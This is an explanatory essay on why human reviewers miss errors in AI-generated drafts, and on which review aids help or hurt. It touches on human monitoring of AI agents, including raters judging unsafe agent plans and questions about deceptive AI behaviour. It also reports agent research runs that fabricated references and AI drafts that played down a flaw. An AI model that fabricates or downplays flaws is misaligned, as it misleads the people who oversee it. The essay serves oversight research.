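Reviewers miss some errors because they decide not to look closely, and others because they look and still don't notice. Higher stakes or better pay might reduce the first kind of miss but do little about the second. Studies of real review seldom separate the two, so most of the evidence comes from economic models and from psychology experiments that isolate one cause at a time.

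### When checking is worth the effort

Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains an error, *d* the chance that checking catches it, *L* the loss the error would cause and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose checking catches half of all errors (*d* = 0.5), an error costs $200 (*L*), and a check takes $2 of someone's time (*c*). If 10% of drafts contain an error, a check saves $10 on average, five times its cost. If 1% do, it saves $1, half its cost. The break-even error rate is *c* / (*d* × *L*), which is 2% here. Below that rate, someone who stops checking saves money on average, although each error still costs $200.

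The break-even rate rises as *d* falls. A reviewer who catches only one error in ten should stop checking once fewer than 10% of drafts contain an error, so people who are worse at checking have less reason to do it.

The reviewer often bears only part of the loss from a missed error. A patient who follows bad advice suffers more from it than the doctor who sent it. If the reviewer bears a tenth of the $200 loss, checking pays for the reviewer only when more than 20% of drafts contain an error. At an error rate of 5%, checking 1,000 drafts would cost the reviewer $2,000 and prevent 25 errors. That would save $5,000 in total, but only $500 of it would go to the reviewer. It is therefore reasonable for the reviewer to skip the checks, even though this leaves the whole group, including the reviewer, $3,000 worse off.

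*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same conflict more fully. A worker can do a task by hand, accept an AI's output unchecked, or check the output and redo the task if they find an error. The employer gains more than the worker from a success, loses more from a failure, and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. The table applies the model's illustrative settings to a worker of medium speed. The AI gets 65% of tasks right, and the worker gets 75% right by hand.

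| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Accepts the AI's output unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checks the output and catches 58% of errors | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A good checker does best by checking, which also suits the employer. But a worker who could catch only a sixth of the errors with full effort does best by accepting everything, the worst of the three outcomes for the employer. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in checking ability can change a worker's choice. Nobody in the model is biased or mistaken about the AI, so light checking is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. But the model has not been fitted to reviewers at work, and it can't show how many real misses come from this reasoning.

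Real reviewers also have to guess *p*, and those who rarely check have little evidence to base the guess on. Seeing a failure can raise their guess, which may be why the programmers described earlier did better right after one.

A survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University fits this account. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of how 319 people used AI in their jobs. People reported less critical thinking about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more when they were more confident in their own.

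Both results fit the calculation, because confidence in the AI amounts to a low estimate of *p* and confidence in oneself to a high estimate of *d*. But the results are self-reported. Someone who accepted a draft without much thought may not remember doing so, and people may disagree about what counts as critical thinking. The survey also can't show whether confidence or checking habits came first, since a person who never looks for mistakes may become confident because they never find any. Nor did it measure whether people who reported more thinking caught more errors.

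### Why careful review costs more as AI improves

An employer could pay for accuracy to reduce missed errors, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as the AI gets better. They call the effect the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose the employer can't see how hard a reviewer works and pays a bonus *R* for each draft that turns out to be correct. Checking raises the chance of a correct draft by *p* × *d*, so it earns the reviewer an extra *p* × *d* × *R* on average. The reviewer will check only if this exceeds *c*, which means that the bonus must be larger than *c* / (*p* × *d*). With the same invented costs as before:

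| Drafts with an error | Bonus needed per correct draft | Average loss prevented per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | $10 |
| 1% | $400 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $4,000 | $0.10 |

The employer pays the bonus on nearly every draft, because nearly every draft is correct whether or not anyone has checked it. When an error costs only $200, checking isn't worth paying for. The paradox matters when errors are rare and expensive. If an error cost $20,000 and 1% of drafts had one, a check would take $2 of effort and prevent an average loss of $100. But an employer who could motivate the check only with a $400 bonus would still go without it.

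Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More complex schemes, such as a prize for reaching a target or pay based on spot checks of ordinary tasks, may slow this growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. The proof covers only schemes that depend on how many outputs are correct, and Yin and colleagues propose using planted errors to avoid the problem.

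These results assume that people care only about money and effort, and that pay for a task can't fall below zero. Many reviewers also care about their patients or their reputation, and a court can fine a lawyer far more than the fee for one motion. Such motives add to the reviewer's share of *L*, but the incentive to check still depends on *p*, so the same motives give reviewers less reason to check each draft as errors become rarer.

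### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people whose only task is to look for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

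There are two possible reasons for such a rise. People might become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they might demand stronger evidence before they say that they have found one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It converts the catch rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* into *z*-scores (positions on a bell curve) and calculates

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

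criterion *c′* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well someone distinguishes targets from non-targets. The criterion measures how much evidence they require, and a higher value means that they are readier to say "nothing there". In this invented example, three reviewers have the same sensitivity (2.0):

| Criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% |
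| 0.7 (cautious about reporting an error) | 62% | 4.5% |
| 2.3 (most right verdicts when 1% of items are faulty) | 10% | 0.05% |

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. The analysis did not find a smaller shift in criterion among radiologists and airport security staff than among novices.

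The last row of the table shows that carelessness alone doesn't explain these misses. When only 1% of items are faulty, most faint suspicions are false alarms, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should ignore them, and would then catch only one error in ten. The low-prevalence effect therefore lies somewhere between deciding not to look and failing to notice. People may be responding sensibly to the odds, but that response is a poor one when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

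Feedback seems to strengthen the shift, which was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there" teaches people how rare targets are. The opposite can happen in some other tasks, where people sort items one at a time without feedback. They start to include more borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. People who review AI drafts seldom learn whether each verdict was right, so the shift may be weaker at work than in many laboratories.

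The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. All of the experiments used visual search, such as looking for a letter among other letters or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Finding a wrong date in a report takes knowledge as well as attention, because a wrong date doesn't look different from a right one.

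Attention may also drift when there is little to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked when their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This is hard to reconcile with a change of criterion alone, because a person who isn't paying attention should also be worse at telling targets from non-targets. Both could contribute, to different degrees in different tasks.

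### Wrong words that fit the sentence

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. This mistake, called the Moses illusion, is a useful comparison for AI errors because the reader has seen the wrong word, knows the right one and still accepts the sentence.

In Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 98 students in Germany answered 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The students were told that some questions might be unanswerable, and they could choose "can't say" for any question. They still answered 49% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions (the catch rate) and 11% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate).

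Lack of knowledge explains very little of this. In a second experiment, 200 online participants later had to supply the right name themselves. The rate of mistaken answers falls only from 54% to 52% if we count just the questions for which they supplied it correctly.

Low motivation doesn't explain much either. In a third experiment, 315 students either received no extra pay or gained or lost 15 or 30 cents per answer. A perfect score at the higher rate was worth €12.

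| Payment per answer | Distorted questions answered as if sound | Distorted questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 40% |
| 15 cents | 45% | 43% |
| 30 cents | 40% | 45% |

The drop in mistaken answers was statistically significant, but the increase in distortions caught was not. Even with money at stake on every question, people missed about as many distortions as they caught.

The leading explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches. People associate Moses with Noah, the Ark and the Bible, so his name can pass for Noah's. In the experiments by Erickson and Mattson that first demonstrated the illusion, it disappeared when the name was Nixon instead of Moses. When people had to judge statements true or false, putting the wrong name at the start cut the rate of missed errors from about 52% to 27%.

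The second result suggests that reviewers would do better than people answering trivia questions, though still not well, because a reviewer's job is closer to judging whether a statement is true. Language models produce words that are likely in context, so their mistakes are probably more often like replacing Noah with Moses than like replacing him with Nixon. A real judge's name on the wrong case, or a common drug in place of a similar one, would match most of what the reader knows.

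People may miss such errors because the wording is smooth. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research showing that people tend to judge a statement true if it is easy to process. Song and Schwarz, cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach, found that the Moses illusion weakened when the question was harder to process. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers as a sign of accuracy.

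Fluency is a reasonable clue to accuracy when the writer is a person, because people who know a subject usually write about it more clearly. It is a much worse clue with a language model, which can write equally smoothly about a real case and an invented one. But an experiment on trivia questions can't show how many errors readers miss in AI drafts because the writing is fluent. Measuring that would require testing readers on smooth and clumsy versions of drafts with the same errors.

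### Starting from a finished answer

A reviewer who reads a draft first may never form an independent view of what it should say. Mitchell and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has already seen, among the biases that weaken oversight. People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own.

Anchoring may be why the Greek teachers corrected only about half of an overly harsh grade, whoever they thought had suggested it. But no teachers graded without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error was due to anchoring.

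People can also anchor on their own first judgement. Experts who rated teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores seldom revised their ratings afterwards, perhaps for this reason.

People with strong views of their own can even give an AI too little weight. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, and his collaborators studied hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI tool was better than about three-quarters of them, yet access to it did not improve their average performance. The radiologists adjusted their assessments too little in response to the AI's prediction, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. They also treated the prediction as new evidence when it often rested on the same information they had used. A doctor who opens a finished reply seems more exposed to anchoring than a radiologist who has just examined a scan.

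### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They tested it in three experiments with short reasoning problems that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

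Each participant tried seven problems. Those with AI access could use OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. The 238 who could use the chat got 71.0% right when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the chat also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

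In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. Everyone in these two experiments also did one problem without the AI. The figures for following the AI cover only problems where the participant opened the chat, which happened on about half of the problems in the first two experiments.

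| Condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% | 46% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% |

Time pressure did not make people follow wrong answers more often, but it made those who rejected them less likely to find the right answer. Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the problem themselves 20% of the time. Under time pressure they did so 6% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one.

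Pay and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%. They also made people slightly more willing to follow correct ones, so participants became more selective, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately. The small effect of money on the Moses illusion suggests that feedback may account for much of the improvement, though the tasks are very different. Feedback also showed these participants how often the AI was wrong, which was about half the time, and few reviewers learn this rate. In visual search, when targets are rare, feedback makes this clear to people and leaves them less ready to report one.

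The incentives did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong AI answers. Accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 31% to 46%, but accuracy without the AI rose even more. A wrong AI answer therefore left people about 12 points below their unaided score without incentives and about 19 points below it with them. Each person solved only one problem unaided, so the difference between those two gaps is uncertain.

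The rate at which people followed wrong answers also overstates how often the AI misled them, because many would probably have made the same mistake alone. The AI gave the wrong answer that people are already tempted to give, and more than half of unaided answers were wrong. In the first experiment, people followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the problems where the AI was faulty, including those where they didn't open the chat, but accuracy on those problems was only 14 percentage points lower than without AI.

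It is also unclear how much surrender was involved. Shaw and Nave counted surrender each time a participant followed a wrong answer, but they did not observe what participants were thinking. Someone who read the AI's explanation, tried to follow it and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the number at once.

### Is it sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right?

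Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be the best choice, and their own results give some support to this. In their first experiment, the AI was right about half the time. People's accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of problem, was about 51% with the AI and 46% without it. If people had behaved the same way regardless of how reliable the AI was, having it would have raised their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Current models get such problems right far more often than that.

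An experiment with recruiters supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and that firms have to weigh the AI's quality against the loss of effort. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins calculated from a table in Dell'Acqua's paper that recruiters were 72.3% accurate without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. The better AI did not help them more, which fits Dell'Acqua's argument. But if they had accepted all of its advice, they would have scored about 85%, so on average they lost accuracy by departing from it.

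The objection is weaker for the people who had pay and feedback. They could see that the AI was often wrong, and they got 64% of problems right without it, yet they followed 58% of the wrong answers they received. They averaged 63% with the AI available, so it gave them no overall benefit. However, they may have opened the chat mainly for problems they couldn't solve, where even unreliable advice was worth having.

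A reviewer's position also differs from that of someone who wants an answer. If a reviewer always follows the AI, the final work is exactly as accurate as the AI's, and the review only adds cost. The employer wanted a reviewer for the minority of cases where the AI is wrong. Whether those cases justify a review depends on how much a mistake costs. With the costs used earlier, checking an AI that makes one mistake in 1,000 drafts is a waste if a mistake costs $200, but pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $4,000.

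An AI that is right 99% of the time on average may also be much less reliable on one kind of question, and a reviewer who knows only the average will trust it too much there. Participants in the third experiment had little sense of when they were trusting the AI too much, as they were about equally confident in their answers whether it had been right or wrong.

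## What helps people catch more errors?

Pay and feedback together made people reject wrong AI answers more often, but few employers can tell reviewers after every draft whether they judged it correctly. Most other methods change what reviewers see or the order in which they work. A good method helps reviewers catch a larger share of errors without adding much time or many false alarms, but few studies measure all three.

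### AI help for the reviewer

An assistant that helps someone check AI output is usually a language model too, so the reviewer may have to catch its mistakes as well. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from their 416 raters, some of whom had AI help. With "Top-N" assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from just accepting the model's top answer. With "iterative subtask delegation", the model split the question into smaller parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. Raters could edit these answers and filled in the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer for them to review.

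Both methods left overall accuracy almost unchanged, as described earlier, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. On the questions the model got wrong, accuracy was 16.1 points lower with Top-N, which used Anthropic's Sonnet, and 14.4 points lower with subtask delegation, which used Google's Gemini. On the questions it got right, accuracy was 7.3 and 11.5 points higher. The models were right more often than wrong, so the gains roughly offset the losses. If *a* is the share of questions that the model gets right,

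change in accuracy = *a* × (gain when the model is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss when it is wrong)

Subtask delegation added 11.5 points on the roughly 63% of questions Gemini got right and lost 14.4 points on the rest, for a net gain of about 2 points. If the model were right 90% of the time and raters responded in the same way, the net gain would be about 9 points, but they would still correct only 22% of its errors instead of 36%. The gain from assistance can therefore grow as models improve, even if people don't catch a larger share of the errors.

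Raters with the shortlist often missed a right answer on it. On questions about deceptive AI behaviour, when the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Subtask delegation often left raters little to do. On questions about world cultures, for example, the model filled in 96% of the parts.

The results for unsafe plans by AI agents matter most for oversight. Raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 84.9% with subtask delegation and 81.2% with the shortlist. Help improved their results on safe plans, so it reduced false alarms but also led them to miss more unsafe plans.

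The assistance may not have caused these differences, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random. Each method also used a different model, so a weakness of one model could look like a weakness of the method. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the shortlist, but the assistant had no access to web search for those questions. On questions about bias and fairness, both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

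### An assistant that cites court files

A study of court work had a much better result. When someone sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment without a trial. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented the judgment.

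They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant retrieves relevant pages and extracts quotes, and software checks that each quote appears in the file. The model then marks the requirement as satisfied or not, with a short explanation linked to the quotes.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. On average, students with the assistant judged each requirement correctly about 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less on it.

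| Type of defect | Cases with the defect (of 204) | Catch rate without and with the assistant | False-alarm rate without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% |
| The creditor can correct it | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% |

The assistant raised the catch rate for all three types, but the numbers are small. Going by the percentages, students with the assistant caught 65 of the 73 defects and those without it caught 57. Six of the eight extra catches were cases where the creditor had asked for too much money. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. These also matter in a court because each one delays a valid claim.

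After ten minutes, the website also marked as satisfied any requirement a student had not reached. The unassisted students worked more slowly, so they may have missed some defects because they ran out of time. To that extent, the assistant would have helped students catch more defects by speeding them up rather than by making them check more closely.

Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they did somewhat worse on those items than students who worked alone. They still did better overall because the assistant was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, and outperformed the unassisted students on every requirement.

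### Does evidence help more than a verdict?

The court assistant gave both evidence and a verdict, so its success doesn't show which of them helped. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of support. They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were planted errors, such as the wrong country for a study. One group had the whole article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and another an explanation from a language model but no article.

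| | Whole article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate (estimated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates from the rows above them. Accuracy counts the correct answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones they rejected, while acceptance counts the correct and wrong answers they accepted. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong,

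catch rate = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with AI explanations caught only about half as many errors as the others. Irons and colleagues found that this group did significantly worse on the wrong answers. The smaller gap between the other two groups could be due to chance.

The explanations don't fairly represent what an AI checker can do, because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. They told participants, however, that a different AI would check each answer and report whether it was correct. The model still flagged some wrong answers, and it would probably have flagged more with neutral instructions.

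People given retrieved paragraphs also raised more false alarms than people given the whole article. At the 3% error rate used in earlier examples, 1,000 answers would contain 30 errors. If people behaved as they did in this study, those with the paragraphs would catch about 24 errors and raise about 154 false alarms, while those with the whole article would catch about 22 and raise about 88. The paragraphs would save roughly three and a half hours of judging, but following up the 66 extra false alarms would use up that time if each took more than about three minutes. Paragraphs also seemed less useful for long answers that drew on several parts of the article, where people with the whole text were the most accurate.

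*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), tested more combinations. People rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and different groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

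When people saw search results and quotes but not the assistant's verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% in cases where that verdict was right. In cases where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% they reached without help. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made it significantly lower than with no help when the verdict was wrong. When people saw only a wrong verdict, their accuracy was also lower than with no help, but not significantly.

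These results and earlier research support the idea that showing readers evidence helps them catch errors, while giving them a verdict makes them worse at it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a study in which readers did worse with a convincing but wrong explanation than with no help, and retrieved passages were the safer aid.

But verdicts don't always mislead people. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used a wrong verdict 36% of the time when it came without an explanation, 39% when the AI explained its verdict and 32% when it explained its uncertainty, but these differences were not significant.

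The explanations seemed to reduce checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Those with an explanation may have found what they needed in it or in a single document. Everyone in this experiment saw a verdict, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. It shows only that adding an explanation did no clear harm when the evidence was close by.

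Having the evidence nearby doesn't always protect people from an AI's errors. Jain and colleagues' raters had the quotes on the screen and could search the web, but the AI's verdict still misled them when it was wrong. Their results probably differ from the court study's mostly because of how often the AI was right. The students in the court study followed an assistant that was rarely wrong, while Jain and colleagues' main results come from sentences where the assistant did little better than chance.

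Pointing to evidence is therefore safer when nobody knows how reliable the assistant is on a task. Adding a verdict raises accuracy if the assistant is right often enough, but people will probably catch fewer of the errors that the assistant misjudges. That makes a verdict a poor choice if the human reviewer is there to catch those errors.

Even evidence can stop helping as people gain practice. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after more practice and found that unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A firm that tests an assistant on new staff may therefore get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

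### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide what people should review. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when they kept the AI's ratings where it was confident and used the majority view of several unassisted people for the other 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. It rose to 91.3% when those people were given search results and quotes.

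The drawback is that nobody reviews wrong answers when the AI's confidence is high. The method also depends on that confidence being lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the human answers or only the AI answers, whichever were more accurate overall.

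### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting is meant to direct readers' attention to particular parts of a draft, rather than to particular drafts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, in which research staff wrote two company profiles using text from ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 people took part. One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors in orange and a list of omitted information in blue. A third saw the same markings, plus purple highlighting on text that was probably correct.

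| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and probably correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Time compared with no highlighting | | No significant difference | 43% longer on the first profile, 61% on the second |

People without highlighting missed more errors, by 31% on the first profile and 10% on the second. Marking text that was probably correct took more time without a clear benefit.

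These gains may be close to the best that highlighting can achieve, because people helped to make the highlights and the tool was hypothetical. The researchers also left some errors unmarked on purpose, but the article doesn't give a separate catch rate for them, so we can't tell whether highlighting made people more likely to miss them. Participants' final text was 60% to 80% the same as ChatGPT's, so any error that the tool and the reader both missed had a good chance of remaining.

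Other tests have had mixed results. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people judged products more accurately when colours showed how confident the model was. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that people rated highlighting of uncertain text worse than a plain answer in every category, and were more confident in their wrong decisions than in their right ones. The researchers suspect the highlighting made users too uncertain. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts an answer relied on helped 63 students check answers faster. The paper also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

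Inconsistencies in AI-generated text can help readers catch errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Software could highlight these for readers to check, but it would miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

Automatic tools can now find many errors, but their performance varies. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a language model marked 74.9% of the faulty passages at least in part. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many correct passages a reader would have to check when using the combined list.

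The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested fixed the problem. Highlighting omissions, which produced the largest gain in the Accenture experiment, may therefore be the hardest part of that tool to automate.

Readers may also assume that text without highlighting has passed a check. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a method for measuring a model's uncertainty about parts of its answer, warns of this risk. The method gives the lowest uncertainty scores to errors that the model repeats confidently every time, so these are the least likely to be highlighted.

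How much this matters depends on the tool. If it highlights a share *h* of the errors, and people catch a share *c*<sub>1</sub> of the highlighted ones and *c*<sub>2</sub> of the others, then

overall catch rate = *h* × *c*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *h*) × *c*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose people catch 40% of errors unaided. With highlighting, they catch 80% of the highlighted errors but only 10% of the others, because they pay less attention to plain text. A tool that highlights 71% of errors would raise the overall catch rate to about 60%. A tool that highlights 30% would lower it to 31%. The 71% and 30% match Litvak's best and worst systems. The other figures are invented, and *c*<sub>2</sub> is the one researchers most need to measure.

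### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who have to commit to their own answer first can avoid anchoring on an AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Jain and colleagues cite the standard reference, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), as evidence that making an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues consider the method promising for AI oversight but say that researchers still need to test it on wrong answers that an AI states confidently.

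Writing down an answer before reading the AI draft seems best suited to catching omissions and errors of judgement. A doctor who first listed the urgent possibilities in a patient's message might have included diabetic ketoacidosis, and would then have noticed that the draft treated the child's illness as a stomach bug. Nobody has tested this with the faulty messages that doctors missed. The method would do little to catch a misspelt medicine or an invented court case, because the reviewer's own answer would contain nothing to check it against.

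It also can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks, such as the biology the experts in the teaching study needed to spot the mistake about DNA copying. Those experts rated each video before seeing the AI's scores. Because no group saw the scores first, it is unclear whether this order helped the experts catch the planted errors.

A reviewer who has committed to a wrong first answer may reject a correct draft. False alarms may therefore increase, since people can also give an AI too little weight, as the radiologists in Moehring's study did.

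The time needed to form a view before seeing the AI's depends on how much of the work the reviewer has to do. Rating a video or choosing a diagnosis first may take a minute or two, but writing a whole legal motion first would remove the reason for using AI. Reviewers could instead write down only the few points that a good draft must contain. Programmers could do the same by choosing test cases before they see the code. In the programming study, the difficult step was thinking of a relevant test. Programmers might find that easier before the agent's version has shaped their expectations, but the study did not test this.

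### Fixed approval points

A person can also review AI work at several stages instead of once at the end. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with AI agents that carry out social science research, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In one version, a person had to approve the research question, the method for identifying cause and effect, and the final paper. Fixed code, not code written by the model, handled the data and statistics. In the other version, the agents did everything without stopping for approval. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

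Three experts found at least one critical failure in 72 of the 100 uncontrolled runs and 16 of the 100 controlled ones. Invented references or other fabrications were the main failure in 21 uncontrolled runs and 3 controlled ones. The controlled version changed two things at once, so Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more trials to separate their effects.

| Share of runs with a failure | With human approval | Without human approval |
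|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Failure rates were 15 and 25 points lower with human approval in the two rows, but with only 20 runs in each cell, either difference could be due to chance. Fixed code seems to have helped at least as much as human approval, and it doesn't require anyone's attention.

The definition of failure also favours the version with human approval, because a run counted as a success if the person refused to approve a paper because of a flaw. That definition makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out of circulation. Of the 100 controlled runs, 35 did not meet the experts' standard for a credible method, but only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 runs with a weak method were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them.

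Someone who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero by this measure, so a full assessment also needs to count how many sound papers people refused and how much time the reviews took. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at each approval point or what they looked at there.

One case shows how an approval point can work. The agents proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. A statistical test showed that the two groups had already been following different trends, which undermined the comparison. Early AI drafts played this down, but the problem became more prominent over repeated reviews, and the person in charge refused to approve the paper. Because the test had already exposed the flaw, that person only had to judge how serious it was.

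### Comprehension audits

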